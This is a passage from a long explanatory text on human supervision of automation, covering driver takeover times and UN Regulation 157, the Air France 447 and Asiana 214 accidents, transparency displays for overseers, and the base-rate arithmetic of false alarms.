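| Taking over for the second time | −1.00 s |
| A request with sound, or with vibration, instead of a visual one* | −1.41 s |

The rows with an asterisk rest on five or fewer experiments each, so their exact values could easily change.

Drivers with a larger time budget take longer to take over, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to motivation rather than ability. With ten seconds available, a sensible driver checks the mirrors and sits up before touching the wheel. A short takeover time may therefore just mean that the situation was urgent, and they advise designers not to treat a low average as a goal in itself.

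This may also be why age had no consistent effect, even in experiments comparing people in their twenties with people around seventy. Older people react more slowly in simple tests, but they may get less absorbed in other tasks or choose to take over sooner.

Drivers take over more slowly when they are holding something, because they have to put it down first. On real roads, people reading a printed magazine took 5.0 seconds to switch off the automation, compared with 3.5 seconds for people playing Tetris on a mounted screen. If a takeover could be urgent, Zhang and colleagues would forbid handheld tasks and put reading material on a fixed display.

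The practice effect casts some doubt on the overall average. Of the 129 experiments, 92 tested the same people in several conditions, so many of the recorded takeovers came from people who had already done at least one that day. A car owner might get their first real request on the motorway after months of uneventful trips, with no experimenter nearby to suggest that something is about to happen.

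### A worked prediction

Conditions such as urgency and handheld tasks often occur together, so Zhang and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that estimates each one's separate contribution. The model adds these contributions to a baseline value to give the natural logarithm of the mean takeover time, T. The baseline situation is urgent (a time budget of 8 seconds or less) and involves a car with at least conditional automation. The request includes a sound, the driver is doing a visual task with free hands, and no other road user is in the way.

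ln T = 1.0620 (starting value) + 0.2850 (level of automation) + 0.0975 (visual task) − 0.2129 (sound) − 0.4658 (high urgency) = 0.7658

T = e^0.7658 ≈ 2.15 seconds

If the driver is holding the device, the model adds 0.2310:

ln T = 0.9968, so T ≈ 2.71 seconds

At 30 metres per second, a vehicle travels about 17 metres in the extra 0.56 seconds. The model adds a fixed amount to the logarithm of takeover time when the driver is holding a device, so it predicts that any takeover will take about 26% longer. When there is little urgency, the predicted mean is 3.43 seconds with free hands and 4.32 seconds with a device, a difference of nearly 0.9 seconds.

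Other changes to the baseline have effects of similar size. Removing the sound raises the mean to 2.66 seconds, and having to allow for other road users raises it to 2.58. Adding vibration to the sound lowers it to 1.80.

With partial automation, the model predicts a takeover time of only 1.62 seconds. This partly supports keeping drivers on watch, but the figure comes from participants whose task in the experiment was to watch the road. A real driver who has become complacent is much less ready to take over, and a car with partial automation may not issue a takeover request at all.

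### Why the average misleads

Most drivers take over within a few seconds, but some take much longer, so safety depends on how long the slower ones need. Giving every driver 2.71 seconds would leave a large share of them without enough time even to touch the controls.

The log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve, has this shape. Suppose individual times follow it with a mean of 2.71 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.2 seconds. Both the shape and the spread are assumptions. Zhang and colleagues found that a log-normal curve fitted the means of groups, but individual times may be distributed differently. The assumed standard deviation falls within the range of about 0.8 to 1.8 seconds found in the experiments that Liang and colleagues list as examples.

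The two parameters of the curve are then:

σ² = ln(1 + (1.2 / 2.71)²) ≈ 0.179, so σ ≈ 0.423

μ = ln 2.71 − σ²/2 ≈ 0.907

On a bell curve, 1% of cases lie more than 2.326 standard deviations above the mean, so the slowest 1% of drivers need more than e^(0.907 + 2.326 × 0.423) ≈ 6.6 seconds.

| | Takeover time | Distance at 30 metres per second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average driver | 2.7 s | 81 m |
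| Slowest 5% need more than | 5.0 s | 149 m |
| Slowest 1% need more than | 6.6 s | 199 m |
| Slowest 0.1% need more than | 9.2 s | 275 m |

At a rate of one in a hundred, ten thousand drivers in a million takeovers would travel 200 metres before making a first input. The result is also sensitive to the assumed spread. If the standard deviation were 1.8 seconds instead of 1.2, with the same average, the slowest 1% would need more than 9.2 seconds.

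Even this calculation probably makes drivers look quicker than they are. Participants who never react have no takeover time to record, so the published averages leave out the worst cases. A smooth curve fitted to people who are awake also can't predict how long someone who has fallen asleep will take. Zhang and colleagues say their analysis can't be used to set a safe time budget.

### How much time should the machine give?

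Experiments with distracted drivers have commonly given them seven seconds to take over. Under the assumptions above, about 1 driver in 140 would still not have touched the controls by then. An early experiment by Gold and colleagues, which did much to make seven seconds popular, found that drivers given that much time still understood the situation around them poorly. Liang and colleagues collect examples in which researchers recommended anything from 5 to 15 seconds.

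Liang and colleagues argue that no fixed number will suit everybody, and propose a formula instead:

time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

The buffer gives the driver time to complete the manoeuvre after the first input and absorbs errors in the prediction. It needs to be large. Across the listed studies, takeover time averaged 2.65 seconds, and the recommended budgets left another 6.00 seconds. One research team compared buffers of 3, 4, 5 and 6 seconds and found that 4 seconds was the shortest that kept collisions within its set limit.

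The time budget depends heavily on which takeover time goes into the formula. In the worked example, adding a 4-second buffer to the average takeover time of 2.7 seconds gives a budget of 6.7 seconds. The slowest 1% of drivers would take 6.6 seconds to make their first input, leaving a tenth of a second to avoid the obstacle. Adding the buffer to their time instead gives a budget of 10.6 seconds.

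A car that could judge how ready its driver is wouldn't have to give every driver the longest time budget. It might use sensors to check whether the driver is upright with free hands, and if not, ask them to take over earlier. Liang and colleagues consider measures of physical readiness reliable enough for this, but signals of mental state, such as heart rate, are still noisy.

The prediction is partly circular, though, because people take longer when they have more time. In one experiment, the mean takeover time was 2.07 seconds with a 3-second budget, 2.98 with 7 seconds, 3.47 with 11 and 3.08 with 15. Drivers used some of the extra time before acting but left most of it as a buffer. A car should therefore predict how long a driver would need in a hurry, because a prediction based on unhurried takeovers would make the budget longer than necessary.

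Liang and colleagues think a time budget can be too long. They sketch an upside-down U, in which outcomes improve as the budget grows, reach a peak and then slowly get worse. A driver who takes over and sees nothing wrong for half a minute may treat the next request as a false alarm. The researchers expect safety to level off rather than collapse, and most of the decline to come from inconvenience and lost comfort.

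The curve is a hypothesis that nobody has measured, though some evidence fits it. Researchers who tried time budgets from 3 to 60 seconds concluded that 10 was acceptable, and others judged 7 seconds too long at 80 km/h but suitable between 100 and 130 km/h. But in a study of older people, participants preferred 45 seconds to 15. So if there is a peak, it probably differs from person to person, and there is much stronger evidence that too little time is dangerous than that too much is.

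In practice, the range of a car's sensors often limits how much warning the driver gets. At 30 metres per second, a car must detect an obstacle 300 metres away to give ten seconds' warning. Zhang and colleagues would rather engineers work on longer-range sensors and on sending warnings between cars than on more sophisticated alarms.

### Simulators and real roads

Only 5 of the 129 experiments used a real car. The rest used simulators, which could bias the results in either direction. Participants who know they can't get hurt may take their time. They also know they are in a takeover experiment, so they may be more prepared than an ordinary driver.

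The real-road figures don't show which effect is larger. Liang and colleagues cite records of 1,143 takeovers from four vehicle manufacturers, averaging 1.14 seconds, less than half the average in the 2019 analysis. But the road tests with a hidden driver gave averages of 3 to 5 seconds. The manufacturers' drivers may well have been test drivers watching for trouble, while the people in the hidden-driver tests were playing games or reading in situations that weren't urgent. The driver's task seems to explain more of the difference than the simulator does.

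The direction of the effects is therefore more trustworthy than their size in seconds. Putting down a magazine very likely slows people on real roads too, but the delay is much less likely to be exactly 0.56 seconds.

### The rules for handing over

UN Regulation 157 is the main international rule on handing control back to a driver. It covers conditionally automated driving on motorway-type roads. It took effect in January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to United Nations treaty records. The original version allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h. The United Nations' amended *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which came into force in 2023, raised the limit to 130 km/h.

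The regulation sets out a sequence for a driver who doesn't respond:

| Time since the request began | What the car must do |
| --- | --- |
| 0 seconds | Give a visual signal together with a sound, a vibration or both; suspend entertainment on the built-in screens; keep driving |
| 4 seconds at the latest | Make the warning stronger |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | Start a minimal-risk manoeuvre, which brings the car to a stop |

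The car must normally wait at least ten seconds before it begins to stop, but after a severe failure it may begin at once. If the log-normal assumptions held, about 1 driver in 2,000 would still not have made an input within those ten seconds.

For an event known in advance, such as the car's motorway exit, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before it gets there if nobody takes over. At 130 km/h, the car covers about 361 metres during a ten-second wait. Braking at 4 metres per second squared, the most that the regulation normally allows in a minimal-risk manoeuvre, takes another 163 metres. The request must therefore come at least 524 metres ahead, or about 19 seconds before the car would come to rest, unless the car slows down during the wait.

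When something unexpected happens, such as a load falling off a lorry, the car must request a takeover as soon as it detects the problem, which may be far too late for a driver. The original version of the United Nations' *UN Regulation No 157* (2021) required sensors to reach at least 46 metres ahead, a distance a car covers in 2.8 seconds at 60 km/h. Many drivers in the worked example would not have touched the controls by then. The car could stop within about 35 metres at the same moderate rate of braking, so it has to handle the emergency itself. If a collision is imminent, the regulation requires the car to brake as hard as necessary or, where appropriate, steer clear.

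This division of work seems right, because a takeover request can bring a driver back in time for roadworks half a kilometre away but is almost useless against something that will hit the car in three seconds.

### What a good handover needs

The request to take over should come early and be specific. Regulation 157 requires the car to show a picture of hands on a steering wheel, which makes clear what the driver must do but not why. A message such as "Right lane closed in 400 metres" would help the driver look in the right place and choose a response. Zhang and colleagues found that requests indicating where the hazard was didn't shorten the average takeover time, but they point out that such requests could still improve the quality of the takeover.

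It must also be clear whether the driver or the car has control. An accidental nudge of the wheel shouldn't switch the automation off, and a driver who has only half taken over shouldn't be left steering alone. The United Nations text therefore sets conditions for switching the automation off. When the car asks the driver to take over and he takes hold of the wheel, he gets control only if the car also confirms that he is attentive, for example that he is looking at the road. Pressing the brake slows the car but doesn't end the automation unless he is also holding the wheel.

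After the automated system switches off, the car is not allowed to switch automatically to another mode that keeps steering or controlling the speed. Without that rule, drivers could think they had full control while the car was still doing part of the driving, or think the car was still steering when it wasn't. Researchers call such mistaken beliefs mode confusion.

Control can also pass gradually. The regulation allows the car to keep helping with the steering after the handover and to reduce that help little by little, so that the driver gets used to the wheel. This might soften the sharp first movements people make when they take over in a hurry. But it also makes it less obvious who is steering, which is a good reason to keep the transition short and indicate clearly when it ends.

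If nobody responds, the car should stop where the risk is lowest, with its hazard lights on. It may change lanes to reach the hard shoulder if it is equipped to do so. Otherwise it stops in its own lane. Stopping in a motorway lane is also dangerous, so "minimal risk" means only less risk than the alternatives. The driver can't switch the automation back on until the car has been turned off and restarted.

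How far people can rely on this last resort depends on the machine. An industrial robot arm can usually stop where it is, which gives its operator time to think. A remote helper may first have to work out which vehicle needs help and where it is, so they depend even more on the vehicle being able to stop safely and wait.

### The cars on sale in late 2026

Few drivers will receive these requests, because car makers have been withdrawing conditional automation. Mercedes-Benz began selling its Drive Pilot system in Germany in May 2022, for use in heavy motorway traffic at up to 60 km/h. According to Green Car Congress' *Mercedes-Benz begins sales of DRIVE PILOT Level 3 conditionally automated driving* (2022), the driver had at most ten seconds to respond before the car made an emergency stop. Mercedes later raised the German limit to 95 km/h. The American version worked only in clear daylight,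 at up to 40 mph, on certain highways in California and Nevada, according to Jacobs's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*.

Mercedes released the updated S-Class and EQS in 2026 without Drive Pilot, which earlier versions had offered. In Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz*, the company's technical chief, Jörg Burzer, concedes that the system arrived too early and was too restricted to be very useful to customers. Mercedes is working on a successor for speeds up to 130 km/h but has given no date.

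BMW decided to drop its conditional automation system from the updated 7 Series, and Stellantis shelved its programme in 2025, according to S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026). The analysts blame high cost, weak demand and slow regulation. Each country has to write the 130 km/h rules into its own law, and by April 2026 only a few had, including Germany, Croatia and the Czech Republic. Another factor is that the manufacturer is liable while the system is on. Carmakers elsewhere, from China to North America, still say they intend to offer conditional automation.

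The German makers are turning to more capable partial automation, which can change lanes and, in Mercedes's case, handle city junctions. Partial automation has no formal handover, but the driver may still need to take over. A driver who looks up from a phone to find the car drifting towards a barrier has to go through the same steps, but isn't guaranteed ten seconds to do so and may not be asked to take over at all.

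### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet. The captain was on a rest break, and two co-pilots were in the cockpit. Ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, the readings became inconsistent, and the autopilot disconnected. About a second later, one of the co-pilots said he had the controls.

This takeover was excellent by the usual measure, faster than nearly every average in the 2019 analysis, but the pilot pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift to hold it up. It fell into the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

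The 2012 final report by France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, concluded that the crew never diagnosed the stall, although a warning sounded for most of a minute. They noticed early on that they had lost their airspeed readings but didn't connect this with the procedure for unreliable airspeed, which is essentially to hold a set nose angle and engine power until the readings are reliable again. Valid readings returned within about a minute.

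The aircraft's computers had detected that the airspeed readings disagreed, but the BEA found that the cockpit had no clear display of this. The pilots learned that the autopilot was off and then had to work out why from other messages, at night, while flying by hand at an altitude where small control movements have large effects. An explicit message that the airspeed was unreliable would have given them the diagnosis and pointed them to the procedure.

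It also became unclear who had control. At one point the other co-pilot announced that he was taking over, and his colleague took control back almost at once without saying so. The two sidesticks on an A330 aren't linked, so neither pilot could feel how the other was moving his.

The missing message wasn't the only cause. The BEA also noted that the co-pilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude or in handling unreliable airspeed there, and other crews had lost their readings in similar conditions and kept control. Recognising a failed instrument was also one of the skills that had held up badly among the airline pilots Casner and colleagues tested in a simulator.

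Extra seconds at handover would have helped this crew only if they had used them to find out what was wrong. An airliner also can't pull over and wait. When a machine has no safe way to stop, the person taking over has to start correcting the problem almost immediately, so they need to know the reason for the handover as soon as they get the controls.

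## What should a machine tell the person overseeing it?

The pilots of Air France 447 needed to know why their autopilot had disconnected. An overseer also needs information while the machine is still working, when there is the most time to prevent a failure. But nobody can take in everything a machine could display, so designers have to choose what it shows.

### The minimum

An overseer needs to know at least which functions the machine is controlling, what it has detected, what it will do next and how close it is to its limits.

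A driver using partial automation behind a motorcyclist needs the dashboard to show more than that the system is on. If it shows that the car is controlling its speed but has stopped steering, she knows she has to steer. If it shows the cars around her but not the motorcycle, she can tell that the car has missed it and get ready to brake. Advance notice of a lane change gives her time to check the mirror, and a warning that the car is losing the lane markings gives her time to take the wheel.

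A driver can use a picture of the vehicles her car has detected because she can compare it with the road. The picture is much less useful to someone who has no other view of the scene.

### Mode confusion

Many machines have modes, settings that change what the machine controls or how it responds to the same input. When modes look alike, people can easily be mistaken about which functions the machine is controlling, an error called mode confusion. Typing a password with caps lock on is a similar but harmless mistake.

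In the 1990s, Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied how airline pilots used the flight management system, the computer that can fly a programmed route. They collected pilots' accounts of being surprised by the automation and tested pilots in a simulator. Pilots mostly coped well with routine flying. They had more trouble in unusual situations with little time, where they often didn't know how a mode would behave and hadn't realised they didn't know. Some modes also changed without any action by the pilot at that moment, for example when the aircraft reached an altitude that somebody had entered much earlier, so pilots had to keep track of changes they hadn't just ordered.

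Asiana Airlines flight 214 crashed in 2013 after its crew missed a mode change. *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) lists it among the disasters in which people couldn't cope when automation failed, although no part of the automation had broken here.

A Boeing 777 was too high as it approached San Francisco in clear weather. To descend faster, the pilot flying selected an autopilot mode that instead made the aircraft climb, because the altitude set in the system was above the aircraft. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle, which had been managing the speed, into a mode called HOLD, in which it leaves the levers where they are and doesn't control speed. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change. The aircraft became too slow and too low, and struck a seawall short of the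 runway. Three of the 307 people on board died.

American accident investigators concluded that the pilot had accidentally switched off automatic speed control, and that the crew had monitored the airspeed poorly and abandoned the landing too late. They also criticised the complexity of the automation and how Boeing's documents and Asiana's training described it.

The cockpit display did show the word HOLD, but a pilot could easily take that to mean the autothrottle was holding the speed. "Speed not controlled" would have been clearer because it states the mode's most important consequence. It might not have saved the flight, since the display also showed the falling airspeed and the crew reacted to it too late. Still, a machine should describe a mode by what it leaves the person to do, and should draw more attention to a change it makes by itself than to one the overseer has just selected.

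### Three levels of transparency

Transparency is the extent to which a machine shows what it is doing, why, what it predicts will happen next, and its level of confidence. Engineers who build remotely controlled robots sometimes call a machine transparent when it is so unobtrusive that its operator forgets it is there, which is nearly the opposite meaning.

The best-known model of what a machine should show its overseer comes from the US Army Research Laboratory. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) adapts it from the engineer Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness, in which a person perceives what is there, understands what it means and predicts what will happen. The model has a level of information to support each of these three steps.

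Suppose a hospital robot is carrying blood samples to the laboratory, and a porter oversees it from a desk. Its messages might look like this:

| Level | What it covers | The robot's message |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Current action and goal | "Taking blood samples to the laboratory. On floor 2, heading for lift B." |
| 2 | Reasons | "Using lift B because lift A is out of service. Samples must arrive by 14:30." |
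| 3 | Expected outcome and uncertainty | "Expected arrival 14:26. 30% chance of arriving late, because lift B is often busy at this time." |

If an engineer repaired lift A an hour ago, the first message doesn't show the porter that anything is wrong. From the second, she can see that the robot is working from old information and correct it. The third helps her decide whether to bother. With a 1% chance of a late arrival, she could leave the robot alone. A later paper on the model, *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), also describes how an overseer who can see which constraints shaped a plan can tell the machine to ignore one that no longer matters.

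An overseer doesn't always need all three levels. Chen and colleagues suggest that somebody short of time may need only the proposed action and its likely outcome. They also stress that transparency shouldn't always increase trust. If a display reveals that a machine is unreliable, people should trust it less. Transparency works if it helps people accept more of the machine's good decisions and overrule more of its bad ones.

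### Does transparency help?

Chen, Barnes and colleagues reported that people's performance consistently improved as machines became more transparent, but their evidence came from research programmes built around their own model. A broader review, *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022), found less consistent results. It covered 17 experiments, about half in military settings, that compared more and less transparent versions of a machine. Nine measured situation awareness, which improved in some and did not change in others. Only two experiments found that transparency increased workload, while the others that reported workload found that it stayed the same or fell.

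The benefits of transparency depended on the person's job. When people had to accept or reject a machine's proposals, three experiments found that transparency led to more correct decisions, and none found that it led to fewer. People who supervised a machine and could step in also tended to do better with transparency. There was little evidence either way for people who only watched, because hardly any of those experiments measured their performance.

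These results are encouraging, but they come from only 17 varied experiments. Twelve used students or other non-experts. Four used people the reviewers counted as experts, and in two of those the experts were car drivers. The reviewers couldn't combine the effect sizes because some papers reported almost no statistics.

The review includes three experiments with licensed nuclear plant operators by Skraaning and Jamieson, the sceptics of the lumberjack effect. In the first two, the displays showed what the automation was doing next to the equipment it controlled, and some versions added spoken messages. Operators responded faster to problems, detected more of them and found the work less complex. Their awareness improved only in the second experiment, when the messages explained why equipment had failed as well as what had failed.

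The results were different in the third experiment, in which an automated agent started up the whole plant from cold. Operators in the transparent condition had extra screens showing the agent's current step, past actions and alerts. The screens didn't improve awareness or reduce workload, and operators who had them detected fewer deviations in the plant itself. van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the operators couldn't monitor the agent and the plant at once, and that the separate screens drew their attention away from the plant. That seems plausible, but the automation was also far more extensive than in the first two experiments, so the position of the information may not fully explain the result.

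Ship's navigators benefited more from transparency. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 navigators to interpret the display of an automatic system for avoiding collisions and groundings. The navigators saw 16 simple and complex traffic situations, with the display set to four levels of transparency. With more transparency, they understood the situation better and reported no extra workload. Complex situations normally made the system's reasoning harder to understand, but transparency cancelled out that effect.

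### The cost in time

The navigators took longer to work out the system's decisions and plans when the display also showed its reasoning. The researchers therefore advise caution about showing reasoning when time is short.

Results from other experiments are mixed on whether transparency slows people down. Among the experiments on proposals in the 2022 review, people responded more slowly in one and faster in two, and one found no difference. One reason may be that a display can either add to a person's work or do some of it for them. A paragraph of reasons takes time to read, but a chart with each option already adjusted for the weather saves the overseer a calculation.

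A designer can limit the delay by showing the action first and the reasons after it. *Towards an approach to define transparency requirements for maritime collision avoidance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2023) divides a ship's information into layers for what the system perceives, how it reasons, what it has decided and what it plans to do. In an emergency, a navigator could then read "turning 20 degrees to starboard" before anything else. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) proposes a display that estimates the operator's state and adjusts how much it explains. This could prevent overload, but a display that changes by itself might also confuse the operator.

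### Catching errors or agreeing more often

The navigators' task was to understand the system, but an overseer can understand a machine's reasoning without noticing that it is wrong. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) tested whether people could tell good advice from bad. In 200 simulated missions, 131 students chose between two uncrewed vehicles, weighing travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect the vehicle. A computer recommended one of the two and was right 75% of the time.

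For half the missions, the display showed only how much weight the computer gave each factor. For the other half, it also showed which vehicle the computer rated better on each factor and how the computer had adjusted the scores for conditions such as rain. A careful student could catch mistakes this way. For example, if the computer had not accounted for rain, the rain symbol appeared on the map but not on its chart.

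Students using the more transparent display accepted more of the correct advice, decided faster, found the work easier and trusted the computer more. But they didn't reject any more of the wrong advice, so they had simply become more inclined to agree.

The researchers describe similar results from earlier experiments with the same kind of task. In one, by Bhaskara and colleagues, transparency made people less likely to reject wrong advice and worse overall at telling good advice from bad.

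Average accuracy can hide this problem. Suppose a computer gives 100 recommendations, of which 75 are right, and the following figures describe an overseer before and after a new display (the numbers are invented):

| | Old display | New display |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right advice accepted (out of 75) | 60 | 66 |
| Wrong advice rejected (out of 25) | 15 | 13 |
| Correct decisions in total | 75 | 79 |
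| Wrong advice that gets through | 10 | 12 |

The new display leads to four more correct decisions but lets two more errors through. That might be a good trade-off in a warehouse, but it is a bad one if the overseer's job is to prevent a rare disaster.

Transparency may also help least when people are most likely to be complacent. In an experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, described in the same paper, a more transparent display helped people reject wrong advice when they knew the computer was relatively unreliable, but not when they knew it was reliable. People who expected the computer to be right may not have looked closely at its explanations.

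In an experiment that Wickens presented in a talk at NASA, 48 people with air traffic control experience used a computer that recommended ways to keep aircraft apart. Half of them had only the usual radar view from above, and the other half also had a side view showing the aircraft's altitudes. The computer's advice was perfect for several sessions, but then it recommended a manoeuvre that would have solved one conflict and caused another. The side view improved routine performance a little and made this first failure much less damaging.

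The side view showed the traffic itself, so a controller could see the second conflict directly. The students had to notice that a symbol was missing from a chart, which is harder. This may explain why only the controllers got better at dealing with bad advice, though the two experiments differed in many other ways. If so, designers who want overseers to catch mistakes should first make the facts the machine uses easy to see, and only then explain its calculations.

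### Explanations that persuade

An explanation can make wrong advice more convincing when it gives people a reason to agree but no way to check. Suppose hospital software recommends a drug with the explanation that it is "the best match for this patient's profile". That sounds reasonable whether or not the recommendation is right. If the explanation is instead that the patient is allergic to penicillin, the doctor can ask the patient. The second explanation is useful even when it is wrong, because the doctor can find the error in a few seconds.

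Explanations may also be safer if people make their own decision before seeing the machine's answer, the remedy that Buçinca and colleagues tested. A doctor who has already chosen a drug can use the software's explanation to find where it differs from her own reasoning.

### Showing uncertainty

The evidence is mixed on whether it helps for a machine to show how confident it is in its advice. McGuirl and Sarter gave pilots a system that advised them about ice on the aircraft. Pilots who saw how confident the system was in each piece of advice followed wrong advice less often than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. In the student experiment, showing half of the participants whether the computer was "highly" or "somewhat" confident made no overall difference. These participants rejected more of the less confident advice, which caught more errors but also threw away more correct recommendations.

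The difference may lie in what the labels meant. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* points out that the icing system was right only 25% of the time when its confidence was low. With two possible answers, a pilot who always did the opposite of low-confidence advice would be right three times out of four. The students' computer was still right 60% of the time when it was only "somewhat" confident. Half of its recommendations had each label, so a student who couldn't check anything would do as follows:

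- Accept everything: ½ × 90% + ½ × 60% = 75% correct
- Reject whenever the computer is "somewhat" confident: ½ × 90% + ½ × 40% = 65% correct

The label could help the students only if it led them to check the doubtful cases more carefully, and check them well. The labels worked no better with the more transparent display, which the researchers had hoped would make such checks easier.

Stating a machine's confidence as a precise number doesn't reliably help people use it better. Bartlett and McCarley had people judge whether a pattern contained more blue or more orange dots, with help from an aid that gave its confidence as a rating, a percentage or odds such as 39 to 1. None of these formats made people use the aid better. In another experiment, people monitored a simulated robot that carried supplies for a squad of soldiers. They understood and predicted its behaviour best when its display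 showed its actions, the reasons for them and the expected outcomes. Adding the robot's uncertainty to the display brought no further improvement, according to the 2018 paper on the model.

Showing what the machine is unsure about is probably more useful than showing a confidence score. An overseer who sees "60% confident" has a reason to check but no place to start, while one who sees "Can't tell how fog will affect the boat's speed" knows to look at the fog. Some experiments with uncrewed vehicles found benefits from this more specific information when it accompanied a transparent display.

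A machine can also be wrong without registering any uncertainty. If a car fails to detect a lorry, for example, it can't report uncertainty about that lorry. Displays of uncertainty therefore help with errors the machine can flag as possible, but the overseer has to find the others without that help.

### Why most alarms can be false

An overseer can't study a display all day, so most machines also have alarms. Even a very accurate alarm can be wrong nearly every time it sounds if the danger is rare.

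Suppose a sensor regularly checks whether the brake on a factory robot is failing. The brake is failing in 1 of every 1,000 checks. The alarm catches 99% of these failures but also sounds in 5% of the checks when the brake is fine. In 100,000 checks:

| | Alarm sounds | Alarm is silent | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brake failing | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Brake fine | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,094 | 94,906 | 100,000 |

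Only 99 of the 5,094 alarms are real, or about 2%. In general:

share of alarms that are real = (d × c) / (d × c + (1 − d) × f)

Here d is how often the danger is present, c is the share of dangers the alarm catches and f is how often it sounds when there is no danger. Safe checks outnumber dangerous ones by 999 to 1, so even a small false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than real ones. People tend to look at the 99% and expect nearly every alarm to be real.

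The formula also shows which improvements would help:

| Change to the example | Share of alarms that are real |
| --- | --- |
| No change | 1.9% |
| The alarm catches every failure | 2.0% |
| It sounds in 0.5% of safe checks instead of 5% | 17% |
| It sounds only if a second, independent sensor agrees | 28% |
| The brake is failing in 1 of every 20 checks | 51% |

Making the alarm more sensitive barely helps. A second sensor of the same quality helps a lot if the two don't make the same mistakes. However, the pair would miss about 2 failures in 100 instead of 1. The last row shows that an alarm is more useful where the danger is more common, for example if it is used only on old brakes.

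Wickens and Colcombe (2007) note in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* that, in practice, well over half of the alarms may be false in some systems that warn air traffic controllers of conflicts.

### Responding to alarms and relying on silence

An overseer with an alarm must decide whether to act when it sounds and whether to leave the machine alone when it doesn't. The researcher Joachim Meyer called the first compliance and the second reliance, using "reliance" more narrowly than usual.

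False alarms mainly make people less willing to respond to an alarm. Someone who has checked fifty alarms and found nothing will be slow to check the next, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. Missed dangers mainly weaken an overseer's trust that the machine is fine when no alarm sounds. After an alarm has missed a real failure, she has to keep watching the machine herself, which takes time from her other work.

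In the brake example, a person could sensibly treat alarms and silence very differently. Nearly every alarm is false, but when the alarm is silent, the brake is failing only about one time in 95,000. She might ignore the display until the alarm sounds and then take her time to respond. Whether that delay is reasonable depends on how serious a failure would be, because even a 2% chance of a failing brake may justify stopping the robot at once.

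Designers usually prefer false alarms to misses, because a missed danger tends to do more harm. Wickens and Colcombe tested this choice in two experiments, each with 12 student pilots. The pilots used a joystick to keep a cursor on target, a stand-in for flying, while they watched a small traffic display for aircraft that would come within three miles. An alert helped them but was wrong about a quarter of the time. In the first experiment it made as many misses as false alarms, and in the second it made four false alarms for every miss.

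| | Equal misses and false alarms | Four false alarms per miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alarms that were real | 36 of 46 (78%) | 42 of 58 (72%) |
| Silences that hid a conflict | 10 of 34 (29%) | 4 of 22 (18%) |
| Pilots' ability to tell conflicts from safe traffic (d′) | 1.89 | 3.38 |
| Average error on the joystick task | 273.7 | 244.7 |

The first two rows describe the on-off version of the alert. Someone who is guessing has a d′ of zero. A person who favors neither answer is right about 83% of the time with a d′ of 1.89, and about 95% of the time with a d′ of 3.38.

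The pilots did better at both tasks with the alert that gave more false alarms. They could rely more on its silence, so they had more attention left for the joystick. They responded more slowly to conflicts when the joystick task was easy, which suggests some cry-wolf effect, but the delay was only about a second.

The table suggests why the false alarms did so little harm. They barely changed the chance that an alarm was real, while silence became much more trustworthy. That was possible because about half of the aircraft were on a conflicting course. With a danger as rare as the failing brake, the same choice would flood the overseer with false alarms, and Wickens and Colcombe warn against applying their result to such cases. They also couldn't fully explain why pilots' detection improved so much, because different pilots took part in each experiment and the second alert was slightly more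 accurate.

Sound has a similar trade-off. In the first experiment, spoken alerts helped the pilots detect conflicts more accurately than a coloured border did. In the second, which had more alarms, there were signs that they had begun to disrupt the joystick task.

### Graded warnings

An alarm that is only on or off gives the same signal whether a problem is almost certain or only a slim possibility. A graded warning adds at least one level in between, so the overseer can respond immediately to a red light but finish a brief task before checking an amber one.

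Experiments have given mixed results on whether graded alarms help. Wiczorek and Manzey found that people did better with graded alarms than with simple ones, and Sorkin and colleagues found a benefit when people had a difficult second task. Wickens and Colcombe tested a version of their alert with a middle level, "traffic traffic", below "conflict conflict". The added level brought no general benefit, and in the first experiment it made the pilots worse at the joystick task.

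But the middle level, "traffic traffic", gave those pilots almost no information. In the first experiment 10 of its 21 warnings were real, and in the second 10 of 20, when about half of all the aircraft were in conflict anyway. The top level was about as likely to be right as the simple alarm, at 81% compared with 78% in the first experiment and 71% compared with 72% in the second. The result is therefore weak evidence against graded warnings in general, but it does show that an extra level isn't worth having unless it separates likely dangers from unlikely ones.

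Whatever its levels, an alarm does less harm if people can check it quickly. If a technician spends two minutes at the robot for each of the 5,094 brake alarms, finding the 99 real failures takes about 170 hours. If each alarm comes with a graph of the brake's stopping distance that the technician can check in five seconds, it takes about seven hours. The technician would still find nothing wrong in 98% of those checks, and would have good reason to start skimming the graphs.

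## Can a machine check that its overseer is paying attention?

Displays and alarms help only if the overseer is ready to act on them. A driver using partial automation may not be, so many cars now monitor the driver as well as the road. Because a car can't measure attention directly, it checks for something that usually accompanies attention, such as a hand on the wheel or eyes on the road, and alerts the driver when that is missing.

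### Steering-wheel sensors and cameras

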